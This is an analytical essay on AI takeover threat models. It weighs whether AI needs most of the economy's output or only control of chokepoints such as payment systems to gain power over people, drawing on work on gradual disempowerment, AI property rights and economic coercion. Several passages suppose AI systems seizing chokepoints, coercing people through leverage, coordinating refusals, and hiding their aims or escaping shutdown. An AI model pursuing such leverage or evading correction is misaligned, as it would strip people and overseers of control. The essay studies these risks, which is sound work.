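# Does AI need to run most of the economy to hold power, or would control of a few critical systems be enough?

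## What do the two views claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could gain power over people in more than one way, and people who write about the risks of AI disagree about which matters most. In one hypothetical world, AI does 1 percent of all work, but this includes running the payment clearing system, which works out what each bank owes the others and settles the debts. In a second, AI does 60 percent of all work, in offices, laboratories and factories, but people own every machine, sign every contract and can switch off any system they distrust. AI may have more power over people in the first world, even though its share of the work is sixty times larger in the second.

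On the *output-share view*, AI gains power over people only as it comes to do most of the economy's work. People can ignore or unplug an actor that produces little, but this becomes very hard once it produces most of what they live on. On the *chokepoint view*, control of a few critical systems (payments, communications, computer networks, weapons) could give AI decisive leverage while its share of output is still small.

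Both views concern AI systems that pursue ends of their own, not people who use AI to gain power over other people. Whether AI systems will have such ends is a separate dispute. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asks in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) what it would mean for AI to gain power and for people to lose it. He mostly assumes for the sake of argument that AI will seek and acquire power, though he guesses that it will not do so insatiably. The dispute between the two views rests on the same assumption.

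### Necessity and sufficiency

Stated strictly, the output-share view holds that AI cannot have decisive power over people unless it does most of the economy's work. This necessity claim is easily confused with a sufficiency claim, that once AI does most of the work, power over people will follow no matter what the law says about ownership. The two claims are independent. If AI did 60 percent of the work and obeyed every order, that would count against the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim. The necessity claim would be false if AI did 1 percent of the work and could dictate terms to every bank, but that case has no bearing on sufficiency.

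The chokepoint view claims only that control of a few critical systems could be enough for AI to hold power. Its supporters can accept that there are other routes to power, and that some are more likely. They need only one realistic case, which makes the view easier to defend than the strict output-share view. It is also easier to leave too vague, because even many cases in which an actor grew large before becoming powerful would not refute it. For the view to have much content, its supporters have to specify which systems AI would control, for how long, and what it could get people to do as a result.

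Weaker versions of the two views are compatible. Someone can believe that AI's power will tend to grow with the amount of work it does, and also that control of a few systems could give it some power early. The two may be stages of one process, because firms and governments that hand AI more work will probably hand it some critical systems too. The conflict is between the strict necessity claim, that AI must run most of the economy to hold power, and the chokepoint view, that control of a few critical systems would be enough.

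No well-known author appears to claim that AI must run most of the economy to hold power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human influence over the economy, culture and states can weaken step by step as AI replaces human labour and thought. This would make gradual replacement enough, but it leaves open whether something less would be enough too. Katja Grace comes closer to the necessity claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She suggests that whether AI systems could take over probably depends on how much cognitive labour they represent in total, and describes a possible future in which AI does so little of the world's thinking that whatever fraction went into scheming could not seize much power quickly. But she offers this as a gap in other people's arguments, and she is measuring cognitive labour rather than economic output.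 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, is on the side of the chokepoint view, which holds that control of a few critical systems would be enough. He has argued that people could lose their chance to change the outcome before AI has much effect on gross domestic product (GDP).

### Leverage, chokepoints and self-sufficiency

*Leverage* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, because refusing would hurt them more than it would hurt the one making the demand. Suppose the operator of a clearing system cuts off a bank that has refused a demand. The operator loses one customer's fees, but the bank can no longer settle its payments. The operator's leverage comes from that difference. It has a limit, because a bank that considers only its costs will resist a demand if meeting it would cost more than losing the connection, and will otherwise give in. The leverage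 also shrinks as the operator threatens more banks, because cutting them all off at once would end its own income. If the operator were an AI system whose electricity somebody has to pay for, it might not outlast the banks.

A *chokepoint* is a system or passage that much activity depends on and that people cannot replace quickly. A map application is not a chokepoint, even with hundreds of millions of users, if most of them could switch to a rival the same afternoon, because its owner could demand very little of them. How quickly people need a replacement depends on how long they can do without the original, which might be months for a new telephone and days for the means to pay wages.

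An AI system can also run a chokepoint without controlling it. If a bank's staff let an AI system approve transfers but can withdraw that permission at any time, the system has *delegated authority*, meaning power to act that its human owners have given it. For the chokepoint view, control means being able to run the chokepoint as one wishes and keep others out. An AI system might gain control suddenly, through a single act of sabotage, or slowly, as the people who know how to do the job retire. Until then, people can still withdraw its authority, so the 1 percent world is much less alarming than it sounds.

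AI systems would be *self-sufficient* if they could keep running and be replaced without human labour. Today's systems are far from self-sufficient, which limits how long they could hold a chokepoint against the people who keep the power stations and chip factories going. Self-sufficiency also affects whether AI would want leverage over people. Bales points out that a weak AI system could not get power over people, and that a very strong one might not seek it, because it would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. The danger of AI seeking power over people is greatest in between, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, where AI is strong enough to coerce people and still has something to gain from doing so. He leaves open whether such a zone exists. If it does, leverage over people would be worth most to AI there, and a system that can seize a chokepoint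 but cannot yet maintain its own machines would fall inside it.

### Three meanings of "AI's share of output"

An actor's share of output is the fraction of an economy's production that the actor performs, owns or directs. For people and firms these often go together. For AI they separate, and a figure for one can badly mislead about the others:

- **Work that AI performs.** This covers every task that an AI system does, paid or unpaid, whether or not a person checks the result.
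- **Income that AI firms earn.** This is money that customers pay to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it belongs to those companies and their shareholders.
- **Assets that AI directs without human approval.** This covers money, machines and staff that an AI system can commit on its own decision.

When a student uses a free chatbot to draft a letter, AI does more work but AI firms' sales don't increase. An automated fund manager that moves a pension scheme's savings without human approval might use only a few minutes of computing a day and direct billions.

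Grace distinguishes doing work from holding power because, she argues, most human power comes from taking part in society, through having a job, rights, a bank account and people who listen. AI systems may get few of these. People will usually sell the work that AI does, the proceeds will go to the human owners, and the AI will probably receive no wages, since it does not need them to work. On this account, AI could write most of the world's software without gaining any social standing. Grace allows that an AI system that writes advertisements might still gain a little influence that nobody meant to give it, by finding wording that satisfies the client and also slightly advances some aim of its own.

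If "share of output" means the assets that AI directs without approval, the output-share view that AI needs a large share to have much power is true almost by definition, and an AI system that controlled payments would already count as having a large share. The view is a substantive claim if "share" means the share of work that AI performs.

### Power over whom, and to do what

"Power", like "share", can mean different things. Bales borrows two notions from political theory. *Power-over* is the ability to get other people to do things they otherwise would not do, and leverage is one way of having it. *Power-to* is the ability to do a wide range of things oneself. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition, but a gain in power-to need not come at anyone's expense. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more, and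 so can the patients. Bales notes that the standard argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, because money and technology help with almost any goal. That argument therefore doesn't show that people would end up with less power.

Doing most of the work would give AI more power-to, but the argument that it would also have power over people needs a further step. For that step, Bales suggests that AI might take scarce resources, or use its abilities to reshape the world in ways that suit people less or to gain power over them directly. Even then, an AI system that wanted human labour could pay for it, and might prefer that to using force, because people it attacked would fight back with whatever other AI they had.

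How far the power reaches matters at least as much as its type. The narrowest kind is *power over particular people or firms*, such as a supplier's power over a company that cannot operate without that supplier's model. *Power to block* is the ability to stop something from happening, and it can be very large without amounting to government. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution but cannot pass one alone. *Power to rule* is the ability to keep deciding what gets done across many matters. In Bales's scheme, the matching loss is *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

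Controlling a chokepoint most naturally gives an actor the power to block. Whoever controls payments can stop them, but it is much less clear that they could make a country raise an army or rewrite its school curriculum. Blocking might still be enough for some of an AI's purposes. Bales observes that an AI system that only wanted people to pose no threat might just have to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do with their citizens. He also concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment. So some of the disagreement may be verbal, because one view uses "power" to mean the ability to block and the other uses it to mean the ability to govern. The remaining question is whether an actor could use the first ability to gain the second before people found a way around the chokepoint.

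### How large AI is now

Of the three meanings of share, the income of AI firms is the easiest to measure. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Guardian report cited in NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. World GDP was $118 trillion in 2025, according to a World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The two firms' combined run-rate revenue equals about 0.11 percent of world GDP.

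The figure is rough, no more precise than "about a tenth of one percent." A run rate overstates what a growing company has actually earned. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Third-quarter sales were $16.96 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI, and four such quarters would come to 0.09 percent of world GDP. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cautions that the firms have calculated revenue in different ways. Revenue also includes money that the AI firms pay others for computing, whereas GDP counts only the value that each firm adds. On the other hand, the sum is too low as a measure of the whole industry because it leaves out Google and every other developer.

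Revenue surely understates the work AI performs. Only about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, 8.5 percent of its weekly users according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so more than a billion use it for free. Those who pay presumably get work worth more than the price, though nobody knows how much more. If AI's work were worth ten times what the two firms charge, it would equal about 1 percent of world output. To reach 60 percent, it would have to be worth about 540 times what they charge. The research firm IDC puts AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031 at $22.5 trillion, an estimate that Anthropic thinks is probably too low, as Mint reports. Even if all of that fell within five years, it would average under 4 percent of 2025 world GDP a year.

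Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters. If Anthropic and OpenAI both kept growing at that pace, their combined revenue would pass 1 percent of world GDP in about a year and a half. Neither looks certain to do so, because Anthropic's growth had slowed from more than 140 percent the quarter before, and OpenAI's revenue run rate was roughly the same in November as in September.

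None of these sums measures how much authority AI has. A law firm that uses AI to tidy its prose may pay the same amount as a bank that lets AI approve loans. Authority also doesn't match ownership, even among the people at the top of the industry. Observer reports that under the structure for Anthropic's stock-market listing, chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special class of share, while a separate trust elects most of the board.

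## Why might AI have to run most of the economy before it holds power?

The case for the output-share view starts from the power that ordinary people already have. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and officials, and armies need soldiers who follow orders. One worker or soldier counts for very little, but a government that loses the cooperation of most of them cannot function. The argument from there to the output-share view has four steps:

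1. People have power over firms, states and armies because these institutions need their work, taxes and consent.
2. As long as the need lasts, people can withhold these things, so whoever runs an institution has to keep them at least partly satisfied.
3. AI can end the need only by replacing people in most functions. If AI replaced accountants and translators but not farmers, electricians and soldiers, the people in those remaining jobs could still bring a ruler to terms, even an AI ruler.
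4. AI therefore cannot have decisive power over people until it does most of the economy's work.

Some people who worry about AI find the first two steps persuasive. One commenter on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argued that even fairly serious *misalignment* (AI systems having aims that people did not intend) might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. Another added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, because they needed them.

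Even if the four steps are right, they don't show that doing most of the work would be enough for AI to hold power. That depends on what happens to people once nobody needs their work, which Kulveit and colleagues have described in detail.

### Gradual disempowerment

Their core claim is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mostly because they need people. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit summarises the argument by saying that once human thought stops being useful to these systems, they will probably serve human interests less. People steer the systems on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the systems also have to accommodate people because they run on human labour and thought. The authors think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

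Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP in the United States, and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A coffee shop sells what its customers like because they have money, which they get mainly by working. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and firms would have less reason to make what those people want unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

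Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to rely more on AI. A firm that insists on human oversight will be slower than one that gives AI more authority. A firm can also copy an AI worker for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social security contributions and minimum wages for people but not for AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take them.

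People might not suffer at first. In the paper's simplified model, the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period, and wages rise for a while, then collapse before automation is complete. The authors distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking fraction of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials.

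**Culture.** The authors treat ideas and customs as things that spread by copying. Until now, ideologies have needed human followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful an ideology could be. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems wrote, spread and acted on ideas themselves. In a milder outcome, human culture would flourish at the margins, which the authors compare to many Indigenous cultures in North America that are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

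Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and answer to them less. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect in other states. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the population they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove that risk, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew.

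People usually count on these systems to check each other, as when a state regulates a market. The authors doubt this will work. One system's influence on another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. Repairing one system can also weaken another. A government could replace lost wages with payments funded by taxes on AI, but then citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes. And firms, states and individuals each have reasons to replace people with AI, so all the systems could drift away from human interests at the same time.

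Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI system to want power. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that the danger would remain even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. Gradual disempowerment is therefore imperfect support for the output-share view, because people could lose power without any AI system gaining it. For example, if thousands of obedient programs ran a ministry and nobody could redirect them, the minister would have lost control, but it would be hard to say who had gained it.

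The paper also presents its account as "an alternative scenario" to sudden takeover, not the only path. Duvenaud has written that too little money still goes into preventing a *treacherous turn*, in which AI systems behave well until they are strong enough to rebel.

The early stages may not require AI to replace people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams outcompete unaided people, and their work expresses values that their human members would not otherwise hold, important work could drift away from human values while people still take part in all of it.

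### Would people still own the machines?

Davidson's main objection is that people could still have income after losing their wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, they might have little to save, because they are easy to copy and competition could push their wages down to roughly the cost of the computing they run on. If their wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Davidson accepts that a small fraction of people might own most of the capital, so he expects power to become concentrated in a few people and thinks it much less likely that everyone would lose it. He guesses that universal disempowerment with aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

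Kulveit replied that the state enforces both property rights and taxes, so people who live on investments would rely on it more heavily. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more, given that property already depends entirely on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a pensioner who loses his pension may starve because he can't fall back on wages, as a worker who loses her savings can. That seems right, and it matters most for people who own little.

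The same author pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. As a commenter noted, the rules that keep them out apply at least as strongly to AI systems, so this point only weakly supports the case for AI.

One critic of Davidson's claim about low AI wages said that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their prices towards their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build lasting advantages. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the lower limit, though he thought they might come close.

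Kulveit also doubts that formal power would keep its force. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has lost almost all say in how the money is used. If government AI served the state as an institution, presidents and ministers might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship. One commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as a model of gradual decline, but it doesn't refute the narrower point that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

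The hardest question for Kulveit and colleagues is why the people at the top would let AI take over. Davidson imagines a few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies, each with truthful AI advisers who warn them of what is coming, and asks why they wouldn't agree to stop. One of the paper's authors answered that some leaders might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over their domain afterwards, and that others would have to do the same to keep up. The same author was more worried that aligned AI might perform so much worse than misaligned AI that competition would drive people to use the misaligned kind. Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned AI, but he would call that a problem of misalignment. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much performance people would have to give up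 to keep AI aligned, which nobody knows yet.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats alignment as the first of two phases. In the second, people would have to keep control of the future while AI outperformed them at almost everything by a growing margin. He thinks a good outcome is especially unlikely if people lose control by accident.

Another criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and writers who went on strike over the use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence, but Jedlička expects the outcome to differ between the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ.

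Jedlička is probably right that the early stages would be turbulent. But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance would be easiest early on, when many people would not yet see the need for it. On differences between countries, they argue that a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that did not.

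### Performing, owning and withholding work

Even if AI came to do most of the work, it might not hold power. Enslaved people and serfs did much of the work in some economies without ruling them. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people made up nearly nine-tenths of the population in the 1780s and did almost all the work on the sugar and coffee plantations. They were themselves property, owned none of the crop, and faced torture or death if they refused to work.

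The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791, and by 1804 they had defeated the French army and founded the state of Haiti. Their share of the colony's work had hardly changed in the year before the revolt, but now they acted together and took up arms, at a time when the free population was bitterly divided.

Bargaining power therefore depends on who performs the work, who owns what it produces, and whether those who do the work can withhold it together. AI systems today perform a lot of work, but the law treats them as property. If one refuses a task, its user can try another model, and its developer can retrain it.

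People can legally keep ownership of a business even when AI does the work and has great discretion over it. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation", run by AI systems and owned by people, that could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. In an economy full of such firms, AI could produce and direct a huge share of output while people received all the dividends.

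The history of slavery is just as much of a problem for the first half of the output-share argument. Plantation owners needed their workers, but for generations this gave the workers no say in government. A ruler who needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but does not have to obey them if the ruler has enough force. An AI system that controlled enough force might therefore rule over people who still grew the food and maintained the power stations.

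A defender of the output-share view could reply that plantation owners depended on overseers, militias and soldiers, who could have refused. This is true, but it narrows the group whose consent matters to the people who use force. To rule as the planters did, AI would have to replace or win over that group, which does only a small part of an economy's work.

### What could turn AI labour into bargaining power?

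**Property rights** are the most peaceful route. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects AI agents that can plan and act independently to arrive soon, some with aims that differ from their owners'. Those agents would have reason to hide their aims or escape, because their owners could modify them or shut them down at any time. Barnett proposes giving them legal freedoms so that they could pursue their goals openly, by negotiating, trading, and earning money to buy what they want.

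When Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper, Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be so bad. He pointed out that aristocrats lost influence in the industrial revolution but did not necessarily live worse, and most other people lived better. He thinks people could live off their property, much as retired people do now. A sceptic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

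The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar comparison with retirement in *Prefer Law to Values*. Once robots are far more capable than people, he argues, people will have few skills to sell, so they should care mainly whether robots respect their property. He thinks people would be safest if the law that robots used to keep the peace among themselves also covered their dealings with people, whose "retirement income" could then buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he prefers contracts to the much harder task of proving in advance that AI will always have benign values. Under these contracts, older generations pay younger ones to keep specific loyalties. Both arguments concern how people could live safely beside powerful AI, and neither shows that AI would become powerful through trade.

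In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) recommend letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that people and AI could each have reason to attack first if AI lacked these rights. The rights would allow both sides to make many small trades, and they would lose the value of all future trades if they fought. Salib and Goldstein do not think this would prevent every conflict. Part of the difficulty, Goldstein explains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is that the two sides would struggle to judge each other's strength and to make promises the other could trust.

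In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could change the law and would easily win a war. His main answer is that seizing it would destroy trust in property everywhere and ruin the economy. If AI systems relied on the same property law as people, they might leave people's savings alone for the same reason, even if they were strong enough to take them.

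*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this, arguing that AI systems might enforce property rights among themselves and leave people out, just as people never respected the property of the dodo and until fairly recently often ignored the property of people from other cultures. The dodo is a poor comparison because dodos could not trade or make contracts. The treatment of other cultures is harder to dismiss, since those people could trade.

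People might also be the ones who break the law. A reader of *Beyond Control*, a forum post in favour of AI rights, asked why people wouldn't confiscate AI's wealth once there was enough of it to be worth taking. Another reader answered that by then people might be gaining so much from trade with AI that confiscation would hurt them too. Until AI could defend its property, though, its power would depend on the courts and legislatures that recognised its rights.

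AI systems could also take a long time to accumulate most of the world's wealth. Suppose they begin with 1 percent of it, and both they and people reinvest everything. If AI's wealth grows by 10 percent a year and people's by 5 percent, AI will own half after about 99 years. If AI's grows by 20 percent a year, it will take about 34 years. If both grow at the same rate, AI's share stays at 1 percent. Davidson points out that people can have AI invest for them. This could close most of the gap in returns.

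**Coordination** would matter even if AI owned nothing. In one of Davidson's scenarios, about 20 companies develop frontier AI. If AI did 60 percent of all work and the companies had equal shares, each company's models would do 3 percent. If one company's models refused to work, customers could probably find a way around it. But if copies of a single model did the whole 60 percent, one decision to refuse could stop all of that work. Copies might coordinate more easily than human workers do, because they would tend to react to the same situation in the same way. However, their owner might be able to end the refusal by retraining the model overnight to want to work, which an employer can't do to striking dockers.

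**Dependence** is the route that requires the least from AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and states that refused to hand work over to AI would lose out to competitors. Jedlička describes how this dependence could become a political force through an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their employees and the many other firms whose income depends on AI's expansion. The bloc would fight attempts to cut back on AI, whatever the AI systems' own goals. At first, the companies that supply the AI would hold the bargaining power. It would pass to the AI only if the systems could refuse instructions and their owners could neither correct nor replace them in time.

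### Does it have to be most of the economy?

The weak step in the output-share argument is the claim that AI can end the need for people only by replacing them in most functions. Kulveit and colleagues describe several kinds of dependence on people, and these don't all end at the same AI share of output. A government stops needing its citizens' taxes when it can fund itself another way, as some oil states already do through an industry that employs few people. It stops needing its citizens' consent to the use of force when it can automate the police and the army. Both things could happen while people still did most of the farming, building, nursing and teaching.

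Those people could still strike, and a general strike would hurt any ruler who needed their work. How much they could win would depend on whether they could hold out longer than the ruler, and on what the ruler could do to them in the meantime. The output-share view is much more plausible as a claim that people keep some bargaining power until AI can do nearly everything they do, though they could lose most of it well before then.

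## How can a small part of the economy carry large leverage?

Most firms spend only a small part of their budget on electricity, payment services or internet access, but few could work for long without them. An AI system that controlled one of these services could therefore do far more harm by withholding it than its share of spending would suggest. Economic theory explains fairly precisely when spending is a good measure of importance, and economists have recently used that theory to estimate how much power countries have over each other.

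### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to that producer's sales divided by GDP. If an industry's sales equal 2 percent of GDP and it becomes 1 percent less productive, GDP falls by about 0.02 percent. The number of other industries that depend on it doesn't change this result, because its sales already include their purchases.

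The theorem works because a good's price measures what the last unit is worth to its buyer. A baker keeps buying flour until one more sack would add no more to her income than it costs, so losing one sack lowers her income by about its price. But if she lost half her flour, she would lose sacks worth far more to her than their price.

For small shocks, Hulten's theorem supports the output-share view, since disrupting an industry with tiny sales can do only tiny damage to the economy. But someone who threatens to cut off a supply is threatening a large shock. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) makes this point about the closure of shipping routes, drawing on work by the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi on the effects that the theorem leaves out. These effects can be large when firms cannot easily swap one input for another in the short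 run, or when other suppliers have no spare capacity.

### How much does replaceability matter?

Suppose an economy makes its output, Y, from two inputs, X and Z:

Y = [(1 − a)X^r + aZ^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The number a is Z's share of costs at the start, here 2 percent. The number s is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When s is near zero, they can hardly replace each other at all. (At s = 1 the formula has no value, and economists use its limit, Y = X^(1 − a) × Z^a.)

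Now Z falls by half and X stays the same. At s = 0.5, r is −1, so Z^r is 2. The bracket is 0.98 + 0.04 = 1.02, and output is 1/1.02, a fall of 2.0 percent. At s = 0.1, r is −9, so Z^r is 512. The bracket is 0.98 + 10.24 = 11.22, and output falls to 0.764, a loss of 24 percent.

| Elasticity (s) | Output lost if Z falls by 1% | Output lost if Z falls by half | Output lost if Z disappears | Z's share of costs after it falls by half |
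|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020% | 1.2% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.020% | 1.4% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.020% | 2.0% | 100% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.021% | 24% | 100% | 91% |

When Z falls by 1 percent, the elasticity makes almost no difference, and the loss is what Hulten's theorem predicts. For a 50 percent cut, the theorem would predict a loss of 1 percent, which is about right if s = 2 but far too low if s = 0.1.

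The last column gives the share of costs that Z would have if the market set a new price after the cut. When Z is easy to replace, its share falls. When Z is very hard to replace, its price rises so much that its share goes from 2 percent to 91 percent. An actor's share of output in normal times can therefore be a very poor guide to what people would pay to keep what it supplies.

The example gives only limited support to the chokepoint view, because most of the damage in the third column appears as s falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Cutting an input that is merely awkward to replace does about twice the damage Hulten's theorem predicts, which is not decisive. The cut also has to be deep, since even at s = 0.1, losing a tenth of Z reduces output by only 0.35 percent, and losing a quarter reduces it by 2.4 percent.

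The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adjust. A shop whose card terminal fails may lose most of its sales that afternoon, but within a week it can get another terminal or a cash box. The same service could have an elasticity near 0.1 over a day and above 1 over a year.

### When does a large loss give power?

To have leverage, someone must be able to threaten a loss and to prevent it if the target gives in. A power cut caused by a storm can be very expensive, but it gives no one leverage.

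*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this bargain between a dominant country, called a hegemon, and firms in other countries. The hegemon controls some of the firms' inputs and demands money, trade restrictions or political concessions in return for continued supply. A firm will agree only if meeting the demand harms it less than losing the inputs would. The hegemon's power is therefore the difference between how well off the firm is with the controlled inputs and how well off it is without them.

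To measure that gap, Clayton and colleagues compare the logarithm of profits with and without access. They divide the target's purchases into finance and everything else, and in their simpler version the result is:

Power = [b/(1 − b)] × the sum, over the two sectors, of [w/(1 − h)] × log[1 − f + f(1 − c)^((h − 1)/(e − 1))]

For each sector, w is its share of the target's spending on inputs, f is the fraction of that spending that goes abroad, and c is the fraction of the foreign part that the hegemon controls. The elasticity between home and foreign suppliers is h, and the elasticity between different foreign suppliers is e. The number b describes returns to scale and is set at 0.8, so a 1 percent rise in the cost of inputs cuts profits by about 4 percent.

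The most important term is (1 − c), the share of foreign supply that the hegemon does not control. If the hegemon withdraws, the price of the foreign bundle rises by a factor of [1/(1 − c)]^(1/(e − 1)), where e is the elasticity. With the paper's elasticity of 1.78 for finance, a hegemon that controls 85 percent of foreign finance can raise its effective price about 11-fold, and one that controls 95 percent can raise it about 47-fold. For goods, with an elasticity of 6, the price rises to only about 1.5 times its old level at 85 percent control and 1.8 times at 95 percent.

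The effect on the target as a whole is less dramatic. Suppose a country spends 5 percent of its input budget on finance and buys a tenth of that finance abroad, so that foreign finance is only 0.5 percent of its spending on inputs. By the formula, a cutoff would reduce profits by about 2 percent if the hegemon controls half of the foreign supply, 5 percent if it controls 85 percent, 9 percent at 95 percent and 15 percent at 99 percent. In the simplest version of the model, profits are a fifth of national income, so a 9 percent loss of profits is a bit under 2 percent of income. That is a large loss from an input that takes 0.5 percent of the budget, but a country could survive it.

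Clayton and colleagues say that America and its allies would lose an enormous amount of power if their share of finance fell from 90 to 80 percent. They think an alternative provider with a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure. In the imaginary country, the same drop from 90 to 80 percent would reduce the power of America and its allies by about a third, which is a large loss but would leave them with most of it.

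The formula is least reliable near complete control. The paper sets the elasticity between home and foreign finance at 0.89, half of 1.78. Because that is below 1, the formula gives a total loss when control reaches 100 percent, even for a country that buys nine-tenths of its finance at home. If the elasticity were 1.1, a complete cutoff would cost the imaginary country about 19 percent of its profits. The paper calls trade elasticities notoriously difficult to estimate, and it is hard to tell from the data whether 0.89 or 1.1 is closer to the true value.

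Their main estimates use data for 2019. Almost all of China's power over other countries comes from goods, and finance contributes significantly only to its power over Singapore. Finance is an important source of American power, especially when the United States acts with a coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan and Canada. That coalition often controls more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services that a target country buys. The authors think this helps explain why the coalition uses financial sanctions so often.

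Most countries spend little on finance, so its importance comes from how hard it is to replace and how much of it one coalition controls. Under a rule that Clayton and colleagues derive for the special case where h is 1, a hegemon that controls 90 percent of a target's foreign finance and 50 percent of its foreign goods gains as much extra power from each dollar of controlled finance as from about 32 dollars of controlled goods. This is probably the best quantitative support for the claim that leverage can come from a small share of output.

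The model also explains why some services have so few alternatives. A bank wants to use the payment system that other banks use, so the largest system attracts more users and its rivals stay too small to be good substitutes. Wide use makes the system more efficient but also harder to leave. A hegemon can encourage this concentration by selling its service cheaply, which discourages other countries from building their own.

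But countries can anticipate coercion. In the basic model, each country that does so subsidises its home system and cuts itself off completely from the hegemon's, even though all of them would have been better off with no hegemon and no need for such defences. The hegemon ends up with more power if it can commit in advance to demanding less. An actor known to use its leverage freely may therefore lose it.

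### What would closing the Strait of Hormuz cost?

Clayton and colleagues assume that firms have time to rearrange all their purchases, and they leave out most of the ways one firm's shortage causes shortages at others. Veetil and Vemmarath focus on those knock-on effects. Their model covers 80 economies and seven regional groups, each with 50 industries, and uses 2019 as the baseline. For each of twelve shipping passages, they calculate what the world would lose if that passage alone were closed for a year.

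In the model, a tenth of the seaborne trade still gets through a closed passage, and part of the rest arrives by a longer route where one exists. Buyers who have lost a supplier turn to others selling the same product, and sellers look for other customers, but no seller can sell more than it did before the closure. The model also assumes that at least 30 percent of the trade that needs a new partner never finds one. Factories short of an input make less, so their customers run short too, and the calculation continues until the shortages are consistent with each other.

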